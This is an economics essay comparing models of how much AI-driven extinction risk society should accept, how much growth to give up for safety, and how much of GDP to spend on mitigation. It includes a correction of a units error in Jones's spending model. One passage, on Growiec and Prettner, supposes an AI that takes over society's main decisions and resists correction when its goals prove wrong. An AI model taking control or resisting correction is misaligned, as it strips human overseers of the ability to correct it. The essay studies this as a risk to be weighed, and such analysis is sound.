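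Log utility (γ = 1) has no upper bound, and the utility gap between an economy growing at 10% and one growing at 2% widens forever. A more patient society gives that gap more weight, so the same change in the discount rate raises the extinction-risk cutoff for 10% growth from 36% to 60%.

The result for bounded utility reverses if AI also lengthens lives. If AI halves the death rate, r falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, and the discounted years of life ahead rise from about 180 to 2,000. Jones finds that society should then accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 91%, even at γ = 3. Much of this comes from population growth, because he keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. Most of the 2,000 years would be lived by people who would not otherwise exist.

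In another of his examples, the number of births each year stays the same and nobody discounts the future. If everyone lives twice as long, total welfare doubles, so society should accept a risk of up to 50%. This figure is easier to defend than 91% because it doesn't require the population to keep growing, but it still depends on each person's extra century being worth as much as the first.

### Why Growiec and Prettner find almost no risk acceptable

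Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that takes over society's main decisions. Growth speeds up enormously if the AI's goals match human welfare, and everyone dies at once if they don't. Growiec and Prettner assume 1.75% growth without AI and vary growth with AI from 5% to 40%, γ from 0.7 to 2, and ρ from 0.2% to 5%. In their preferred case, with AI growth of 30%, γ at 1.5 and ρ at 3%, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. At γ = 2, the cutoff is about 0.001%.

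In Jones's model, AI poses an extinction risk only when society adopts it. Growiec and Prettner also allow AI to cause extinction later, for example because it starts with good goals but resists correction when those goals turn out to be wrong. They find that society should adopt AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is because, at a time preference rate of ρ = 3%, everything after year 196 has only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, and 0.28% is also the largest extinction risk society would accept at the takeover itself. If extinction came 50 years after the takeover, society should accept a probability of up to about 1.2%.

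Another version of the model has the yearly extinction risk rise with the logarithm of consumption, so growth makes extinction more likely and eventually certain. At a γ of 1.5 or more, society should then refuse AI even if consumption barely affects the risk. If the yearly risk instead levels off as consumption grows, society should accept AI in the preferred case only if the risk levels off below about 0.009%.

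These cutoffs are far below Jones's mainly because Growiec and Prettner assign a much higher value to life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. At γ = 1.5, the value of a statistical life over 40 years would be around $690 million, compared with the $10 million Jones uses.

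The table recalculates their one-time cutoffs with Jones's value of 6 and leaves everything else in their preferred case unchanged.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

At γ = 2, the formula puts today's utility within 0.002% of its ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing and practically any risk is too high. The very low cutoffs for acceptable risk are therefore weak evidence for caution. With the lower value of life and γ = 1.5, society should accept certain extinction if it came at least 63 years after the takeover, instead of 196.

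Jones's calibration is also flawed because it treats very poor lives as worse than death, as the previous section described. At γ = 2, the dividing line is about $5,700 a year. CRRA utility with γ = 2 can't match both what Americans pay for safety and how the world's poor value their lives. This is a serious gap because extinction would kill both groups.

Growiec and Prettner leave longer lives out of their main calculations, although they agree that AI-driven cures would strengthen the case for adopting AI. If one percentage point of their 3% discount rate represents mortality, and AI halves that mortality, the cutoff in their preferred case rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their very high value of life.

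### Objections to Jones's model

Jones says he aims to show how the answer to whether society should shut AI down changes with the assumptions, not to settle the question. He also leaves out safety spending and waiting until AI is less dangerous, both of which could lower the risk. A risk below the cutoff therefore shows that adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but not that it is the best choice.

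The economist Philip Trammell, whom *An Extension for EAs* cites, argues that the ceiling on utility may rise as people invent new goods. A thousand years ago, for example, no amount of money could have bought antibiotics. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the extinction-risk cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 14%. If ordinary research would produce the same inventions 50 years later, the cutoff would be 10%. This makes bounded utility less of a safeguard than Jones's results suggest, because the ceiling is based on prices and choices in today's economy.

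The benefits may also be unequal, whereas Jones assumes that everyone gets the same growth. If only half the population got the faster growth while everyone bore the risk, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 2.5%. Growth that mainly reached poor people would raise the cutoff.

In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) objects that an AI capable of halving the death rate would probably change the birth rate as well. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and brings infinite consumption, the accepted risk rises from 30% in the original model to 52%. Sufficiently high population growth would justify nearly any risk. To avoid this, harsimony tries a version in which extra people add less and less value, and the accepted risk drops to 8%. That is close to Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption alone, because the extra people then count for almost nothing.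 A third version, which uses the logarithm of population, gives 36%, but this figure depends on setting the starting population to 1.

He also warns that a society willing to take such gambles repeatedly would eventually go extinct. After three risks of 30%, the chance of survival is 34%. However, if society recalculates the cutoff after each success, the cutoff falls. At γ = 2, a society that already has 10% growth should accept a risk of no more than 2.4% to reach infinite consumption. If AI has already halved the death rate, a second halving is worth a risk of about 17%, compared with about 26% for the first. A series of gambles would still add up to a large risk, which Jones's model doesn't cover because society decides only once.

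The planner is also an idealization. Companies and governments that compete to build AI bear only part of the harm from extinction, and each may expect that if it holds back, a rival will take the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race and finds that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't stop it. Jones's cutoffs apply to a society that can act together, and may be far below the risks that competitors would take.

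### Models that count only people alive today

An earlier model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, which roughly matches Jones's results for a γ of 2 or 3. It also finds that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because AI might prevent their otherwise inevitable deaths.

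The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest calculation, a person with 40 years left should accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, because the expected remaining life is then 42 years. He then adds discounting, diminishing returns to extra years and progress on safety, and still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

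Discounting alone has a large effect on the cutoff. If the death rate in Jones's second model falls enough to raise life expectancy 14-fold, to 1,400 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 with 10% growth is about 50%. The discounted number of years ahead rises only from 50 to about 93, because Jones still discounts the future by 1% a year on top of mortality.

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the focus on people alive today, noting in *Full speed ahead* that in some of Bostrom's cases society should launch immediately even when the chance of catastrophe is 95%. The simple calculation also gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, after which the survivors live for 1,400 years, though few people would accept the second bargain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies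 that he doesn't claim the narrow focus is correct, or that he would endorse it after weighing everything. His result therefore shows how much people alive today might gain from AI, but not how much that gain should count against the loss of all future generations.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares ways to slow AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Doing safety research first and development later cuts this to 8%, but loses 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports the risk and the lost value separately, without putting a value on survival. If losing control meant extinction, Jones's planner at γ = 2 would still refuse an 8% risk for 10% growth alone, but would accept it if AI also doubled life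 expectancy.

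## How much AI growth is worth giving up to remove a given risk?

With Jones's numbers and a risk aversion (γ) of 2, society should be willing to cut AI-driven growth from 10% a year to about 6.5%, giving up 44% of the growth that AI adds, to remove a one-time extinction risk of 1%. With log utility it should give up only 3% of that added growth, and at γ = 3 as much as 81%. Jones asked how much risk 10% growth would justify. His papers do not include the reverse calculation made here, which finds the slowest growth society would accept to remove a given risk.

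### Turning a risk into a growth rate

In Jones's model of a one-time decision, with the values given in the previous section and γ = 2, consumption growth at a rate g gives a welfare per person alive today of

U(g) = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The second term is the shortfall below the ceiling on utility. With 10% growth it is 8.33, so U is 341.7. A 1% chance that everyone dies lowers expected welfare by 1%, to 338.25. To find the safe growth rate g′ that is equally good, set

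350 − 1/(0.02 + g′) = 338.25

so 1/(0.02 + g′) is 11.75 and g′ is 6.5%. Society should prefer safe AI with any growth rate above that to risky AI with 10% growth.

Society could also keep 10% growth and pay for safety with a fixed share w of its consumption every year. At γ = 2, this divides the shortfall of 8.33 by 1−w, so the shortfall reaches 11.75 when w is 29%.

The other cases work the same way, with U(g) = 300 + 2,500g for log utility and U(g) = 325 − 1/(0.04 + 4g) for γ = 3. The table gives the safe growth rate that is as good as 10% growth with the risk, and the share of consumption society would give up to remove the risk while keeping 10% growth.

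| One-time risk removed | Safe growth rate, log utility | Safe growth rate, γ = 2 | Safe growth rate, γ = 3 | Consumption given up, log utility | Consumption given up, γ = 2 | Consumption given up, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.98% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 5% | 17% | 24% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 10% | 29% | 36% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 4.6% | Reject AI | 20% | 45% | Reject AI |
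| 4.9% | 8.9% | 2.0% | Reject AI | 42% | 67% | Reject AI |

"Reject AI" means that society would do better with 2% growth and no AI than with 10% growth and the risk.

Cutting consumption hurts people today, who are not yet rich, while cutting growth mostly hurts people in a much richer future. At γ = 3 that future loss hardly matters, so society would give up most of the extra growth to remove the risk, but only about a third of its consumption if it paid that way instead. At γ = 2, a society that accepts 6.5% growth is better off for almost ten years than one that gives up 29% of its consumption, and worse off after that.

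The 29% is also far above the 5.7% that the same person would pay to remove a 1% risk if their consumption stayed constant, because life is worth more relative to consumption once AI has made people rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the price of avoiding an immediate 10% chance of extinction at 87.5% of consumption every year, with γ at 1.5 and AI growth at 30%. With Jones's value of life and 10% growth, the price is 81% at the same γ.

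### The compounding argument

People who oppose slowing AI think even a modest slowdown is very expensive because growth compounds. Over 40 years, 10% growth multiplies consumption 55-fold and 2% growth multiplies it 2.2-fold, so a society that chose 2% would end up with about 1/25 of the consumption it would have had at 10%. Even at 6.5% growth, it would end up with only a quarter.

In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy estimates that one year of slightly faster growth would be worth about $1.2 trillion to the United States. If growth per person rose from 2% to 2.1% for one year and then fell back, each American would be about $90 a year richer from then on. Over 25 remaining years of work, that comes to $765 billion for the whole country. He adds $479 billion for the extra 1.8 days of life that slightly faster medical progress would bring. Jones assumes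 AI could raise growth by 80 times as much as this 0.1-point increase, every year.

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for accelerating AI because people alive today would gain better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He points out that nearly every account of how AI could kill everyone assumes extremely capable AI, which could also do enormous good. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have delayed progress in most other technologies too.

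Consumption compounds, but welfare need not. After 40 years, consumption is 25 times as high with fast growth as with slow growth. Under log utility, yearly utility is then 10 with fast growth and 6.8 with slow growth, a gain of 47%. At γ = 2 the figures are 6.98 and 6.55, a gain of 7%, and at γ = 3 the gain is under 2%. At these higher values of γ, the extra consumption is worth less than a modest increase in the chance of being alive to enjoy it.

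Clancy's estimate shrinks for the same reason when applied to an economy that is already growing fast. At γ = 2, a permanent extra 0.1 percentage points of growth is worth a one-time extinction risk of 0.19% when growth is 2%, but only 0.02% when growth is already near 10%. The first few points of growth that AI adds are worth far more than the last few, so a society loses little by giving up some of the last ones.

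The argument against slowing AI holds under log utility, where removing a 1% risk isn't worth giving up even a quarter of a percentage point of growth. It also holds at γ = 2 if the risk is small enough, since removing a 0.1% risk justifies giving up only half a point.

The case for slowing AI is weaker if doing so also reduces gains in health. Suppose that AI also halves the death rate, as in Jones's case of longer lives. If people live longer however fast the economy grows, removing a 1% risk at γ = 2 is worth cutting growth to 6.0%. But if slowing AI reduces the health gains in proportion to growth, society should give up only about 3% of both, which leaves growth at 9.8%. The answer is nearly the same at γ = 3.

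The answer depends a good deal on whether medicine needs the most capable AI. A commenter on Barnett's post suggests speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing language models. Barnett doubts this would work. He says more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI machines, because they depended on other industries, including large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to do more for health because they could build up the whole economy. If he is right, though, the medical gains would take a long time to arrive after AI does, and a later gain is worth less than the immediate one in Jones's model.

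The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different objection to the compounding argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He shows that whether faster progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, faster progress gives humanity more time at a high standard of living. If faster progress also makes the end come sooner, humanity just loses a year at today's standard. In the version on the website of the research organization Forethought, he compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

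Discounting can restore the case for speed, because it puts extra weight on getting the good years early. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, Ord replies that the argument then becomes one about impatience. Jones's model supports this when utility is bounded. At γ = 2, removing a 1% risk is worth cutting growth to 6.5% if the weight on later years falls by 2% a year, and to 4.0% if it falls by 0.55% a year. With log utility, the cut becomes even smaller.

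### How much growth might AI add?

Jones notes that in one standard kind of growth model, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Most recent growth forecasts are far below 10%.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that published estimates of the growth AI will add over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. In the estimates collected in Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the Penn Wharton Budget Model implies an average of 0.15 points a year to 2035, and the OECD expects 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI. At the high end, the research group Epoch's GATE model produces 30% annual growth in world output by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he doesn't expect U.S. growth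 to average 30% over ten years.

The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a figure he calls "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He gave the same estimate in a keynote talk and attributed it to human bottlenecks, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that also forecasts only a modest effect in the medium term.

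The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public about the U.S. economy. The median answer in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050 in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the AI experts in the survey expected 5.3%.

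Jones's model uses consumption per person, not total GDP, so the next table adds only the extra growth in each forecast to his 2%. For the rapid scenario, the extra growth is the amount above the long-run forecast of 1.7%. The last three columns show the one-time extinction risk above which society should give up all the growth that AI adds.

| Growth estimate | Points AI adds each year | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
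|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Cowen | 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 1.8 | 11% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.6 | 20% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Jones | 8 | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| GATE | 28 | 67% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

At γ = 2, the difference between Cowen's half a point and the economists' 1.8 matters more than the difference between Jones's 10% and GATE's 30%. On Cowen's estimate, society should give up all the extra growth to remove a 1% risk. For estimates of 1.8 points or more, it should give up between 43% and 60%, so the answer is roughly half across a wide range of growth estimates, though not under log utility.

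The low forecasts may describe an AI that isn't dangerous, because an AI that adds only half a point of growth is unlikely to be able to kill everyone. It makes more sense to compare the risk with growth in the scenario that would produce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If all of a 1% risk came from that scenario, the risk within it would be about 7%. That is about three times the 2.3% that the economists' growth forecast would justify at γ = 2, but less than the 11% it would justify under log utility. If rapid progress also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would be about 27%, well above 7%, so society should go ahead.

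Better evidence about AI's abilities may not narrow the range much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run outcomes mainly because they hold different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### Growth without AI

The growth rate without AI doesn't appear in the equation for g′, so removing a 1% risk is worth cutting growth to 6.5% whatever that rate is. The rate does determine when society should give up AI altogether instead of slowing it. At γ = 2, the one-time risk that would justify giving up AI is 12% if the economy would not grow without it, 4.9% if it would grow by 2%, and 1.7% if it would grow by 5%.

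*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that stopping AI would shut off "the source of nearly all growth", which would leave growth near zero. A commenter on the post instead predicts that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, because companies would still be adapting it to robotics and other uses. If the commenter is right and AI at that level is safe, society should stop there to avoid a 2% risk, since removing that risk is worth cutting growth to 4.6%, but not to avoid a 1% risk.

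### Who receives the gains?

Everyone would bear the risk of extinction, but the growth may go to only a few people. If half the population gets 10% growth and the other half stays at 2%, then at γ = 2 it is worth cutting the faster rate to 4.7% to remove a 1% risk. When everyone gets the faster growth, it is worth cutting the rate only to 6.5%. If only a tenth of the population gets the faster growth, any risk above about 0.5% is a reason to reject AI.

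Forecasters expect the gains to be uneven. In the rapid scenario, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey thought the richest 10% of households would own 80% of U.S. wealth by 2050. Cunningham's collection includes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Unless the owners of machines shared their income, most people in that economy would face the risk and also become poorer. Taxes and transfers that spread the gains would therefore increase how much risk society should accept, even though they wouldn't make AI safer.

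Gains are worth far more to poor people. The next figures use Jones's formula at γ = 2 to show how much of a 10% growth rate people at different levels of consumption would give up to remove a 1% risk.

- Someone who consumes $80,000 a year would accept 4.6% growth.
- Someone who consumes $40,000, the American average, would accept 6.5%.
- Someone who consumes $20,000 would accept no less than 8.0%.
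- Someone who consumes $10,000 would accept no less than 9.0%.

These figures illustrate Jones's point that the poor would accept larger gambles than the rich. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to the worse off is a reason to develop AI sooner. But this argument holds only if the growth reaches poor countries, and Karger and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which suggests that it might not. They argue that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and weaken the paths by which poorer countries grew quickly in the 20th century. Rich countries would then be exposing everyone else to a risk for very little benefit.

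### When slowing AI leaves some of the risk

The calculations so far assume that slower growth would eliminate the risk. Barnett, however, thinks the chance that AI causes extinction is very low and that delay would not meaningfully reduce it. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If he is right, the amount of growth worth giving up is close to zero at any γ.

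A slowdown that removes only part of the risk is worth giving up less growth. At γ = 2, halving a 1% risk is worth cutting growth from 10% to 8.0%, and removing a tenth of it is worth cutting growth to 9.5%. A slowdown with a one-in-four chance of removing the whole risk, and no effect otherwise, is worth cutting growth to 8.9%. A slowdown could also raise the risk by pushing the work to less careful developers, in which case it would not be worth giving up any growth.

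The amount of growth worth giving up depends mainly on how many percentage points of risk are removed, and little on the starting level. Lowering a 10% risk to 9% is worth cutting growth to 6.3%, almost the same as for removing a 1% risk entirely. At γ = 2, a society facing a 10% risk should reject AI if it can, so the 10% example applies only when it can't. That may be the realistic situation, since a commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* doubts that any pause proposal would be fully effective.

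Barnett's examples also give more support for slowing down than he acknowledges. Engineers can study the wreckage of a crashed plane, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Learning from smaller failures takes time, and a commenter called titotal, who agrees that society adapts to technology as it spreads, points out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. That is a reason to prefer 6% growth to 10%, even if a complete halt would teach nobody anything.

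Barnett says he would accept a short delay for a large enough cut in the risk. The same trade-off applies to slower growth. Safe AI with 6% growth keeps half of what AI adds to growth. It is as good as 10% growth with a one-time extinction risk of 0.4% at γ = 3, 1.2% at γ = 2 and 18% with log utility. Someone who proposes to halve AI's contribution to growth therefore has to show that this would remove about that much risk.

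## How much should be spent on reducing the risk if AI goes ahead?

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home, while the disease killed about 0.3% of the population. Jones uses this as a rough guide to what a society will sacrifice to lower a risk of death. Many experts think the danger from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. In his 2025 model, if AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1%, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation every year for ten years. That result depends on an inconsistency in the model's units. With consistent units, the same inputs justify no spending at a 1% risk and 8% to 16% of GDP at risks of 5% to 10%.

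Jones admits that the Covid comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he and two co-authors had estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The 0.3% is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the lost output prevented. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that during Covid, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. If AI could kill everyone, money spent on making it safer would protect people everywhere, whether or not they paid.

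### The rule for spending

In Jones's model, society divides its income y between consumption c and mitigation x until the danger either strikes or passes. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises. If V is the discounted value of the future that survivors would enjoy, society should maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V, where c + x = y

Moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation costs u′(c) in utility and gains −δ′(x) × V, the fall in risk times what survival is worth. Society should keep moving dollars until the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives a rule for s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

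s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is V/(u′(c)c), measured in years of consumption. A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000.

For a quick estimate, Jones assumes the effectiveness is at least 0.01. At 0.01, 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%, and the rule gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

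### A risk that money can only partly remove

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones needs a formula for the risk itself:

δ(x) = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the one-time risk without mitigation, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, Jones chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He also sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at a half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

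He assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, when someone who is 40 today will have about 30 years left instead of 40. Together with discounting of 1% a year, this reduces the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption. He sets risk aversion (γ) to 2. The table gives his results when one input changes at a time.

| Case | Share of GDP spent each year | Extinction risk that remains |
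|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people also count | 29.5% | 0.56% |

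The last row adds one future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. Every other row excludes future generations.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

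The main figures have not changed since. In the book chapter version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still argues for spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, though the abstract now places the danger within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson (2026), an article from Stanford's business school, still reports average optimal spending of just over 8% of GDP, with zero optimal in about a third of the simulations.

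### Ten years of spending, one year of sacrifice

These results don't fit with Jones's own estimate of willingness to pay (WTP). If a life is worth 120 years of consumption, removing a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP, since GDP equals consumption in the model. Spending can remove only half of that risk, which is worth 0.6 years. Yet the baseline plan spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.6 years of GDP in total, and removes only a third of the risk, which is worth 0.4 years. Society would therefore spend about four times what it gains.

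The gap comes from a mismatch in units. Jones sets income to 1 and counts a single year's GDP as a tenth in the risk formula, so 1 stands for ten years of GDP there. In the value of life, it stands for one year of consumption. The calculation therefore includes the effect of ten years of spending on the risk but only one year of lost consumption. Solving his equation with these units reproduces the spending shares in the table.

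The error also affects his test for whether to spend anything. Let f be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and let W be the WTP, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. Jones finds that spending nothing is best when 10 × f × W is below 1. At his baseline, this product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. He notes that the product falls below 1 if the risk is very small, if money can remove little of it, or if each dollar achieves little.

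With consistent units, the 10 disappears. The first dollar of mitigation then buys about f × W dollars of benefit, which is 30 cents at the baseline, or 42 cents without Jones's approximation, so society should spend nothing. Of the twelve cases Jones reports, only the one that counts future people still justifies spending, at about 5% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%. Spending nothing is best in roughly five out of six of his simulations, and in about half of them if the risk could be as high as 10%.

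Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is correct for a 10% risk and his 8.3% for a 5% risk. The next table gives the corrected share of GDP to spend each year for ten years. In every case, spending can remove at most half of the risk.

| One-time extinction risk | A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | A year's GDP removes half | A year's GDP removes four-fifths |
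|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |

At a 10% risk, society should spend less if spending reduces the risk very effectively than if it does so fairly effectively, because a smaller amount then removes most of the risk that can be removed.

The zero-spending results depend on the shape of the risk formula, which assumes that every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining removable risk. At the baseline, the first $10 billion would therefore lower the extinction risk by only about one in 900,000. That is very pessimistic for a field that has received little money so far.

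### A cost-benefit case that covers several catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley assume that spending reduces risk much more than it does in Jones's baseline formula. Their $400 billion package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's formula, the same sum would lower extinction risk by about 0.0045 points, roughly a twentieth as much.

One calculation starts from estimates by Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five in nine people alive, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

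Shulman and Thornley think the assumptions behind the $646 billion benefit described earlier are too cautious. They consider a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk more realistic, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. With a VSL of $11.8 million instead of $7 million and a discount rate of 3% instead of 7%, the ratio is over 20.

AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemized costs over ten years. About $176 billion would pay for pandemic defenses and $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. The case for the whole package therefore has little to do with AI, but its numbers can be used to test the AI part. If a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion is justified if it lowers the risk by at least 0.0015 points. By Ord's estimate, AI accounts for about one percentage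 point of risk per decade, so the money would have to remove about one part in 700 of that risk.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that cost-benefit analysis would protect the distant future almost as well as a policy designed for that purpose. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and pathogen detection, are also cheap ways to save the lives of people alive today. U.S. agencies already have to run cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, so the government would only need to extend a familiar method. Shulman and Thornley would allow extra spending on refuges, which would come to $1.65 billion a year if Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each.

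They offer no direct evidence that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Instead, they ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know today, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim seems plausible for pandemics, where governments know which defenses they lack. It is harder to judge for AI, because nobody has yet built the systems that would pose the danger.

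### Expert estimates of the risk

Jones relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. A 2022 survey by some of the same team found a median of 5%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10% by 2070, and forecasters on Metaculus put it at about 3% by 2100.

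Shulman and Thornley note that in a previous survey, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers. Most AI researchers are also not experts in forecasting, and they have no past extinctions to learn from. These problems make the median answer of 5% an unreliable estimate of the risk, though it is still a reason to take the risk seriously.

The surveys also don't quite match the risk in the spending models. The 2022 question asked about human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". Disempowerment could happen without killing anyone, and the VSL covers only deaths. If half of a 5% risk were disempowerment that killed nobody, the corrected spending share would fall from 8.3% of GDP to about 0.6%, unless society also valued keeping control.

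The amount worth spending also depends on when the danger will come. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% per decade, which justifies no spending in the corrected model, while a 10% risk in the next ten years justifies 15.8% of GDP. So the case for very large spending depends on the risk being both high and near.

### What does a dollar of safety spending buy?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand) asks how much risk reduction per dollar Jones assumes. Jones's baseline is a guess, and no study has measured the true figure.

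It is easier to ask how much the spending would have to lower the extinction risk to pay for itself. With Jones's values for life and discounting, a reduction of one percentage point is worth about $23 trillion to the 340 million Americans alive today. The next table shows the break-even reduction for a ten-year program.

| Spending per year | Break-even reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0004 points |
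| $10 billion | 0.004 points |
| $100 billion | 0.04 points |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 0.13 points |

To be worth its cost, a program that costs $1 billion a year needs to reduce the probability of extinction by only 1 in 230,000. One that costs 1% of GDP would have to eliminate about an eighth of a 1% risk. The case for the smaller program is therefore strong even if one doubts that safety research achieves much, while the larger program requires real confidence in that research.

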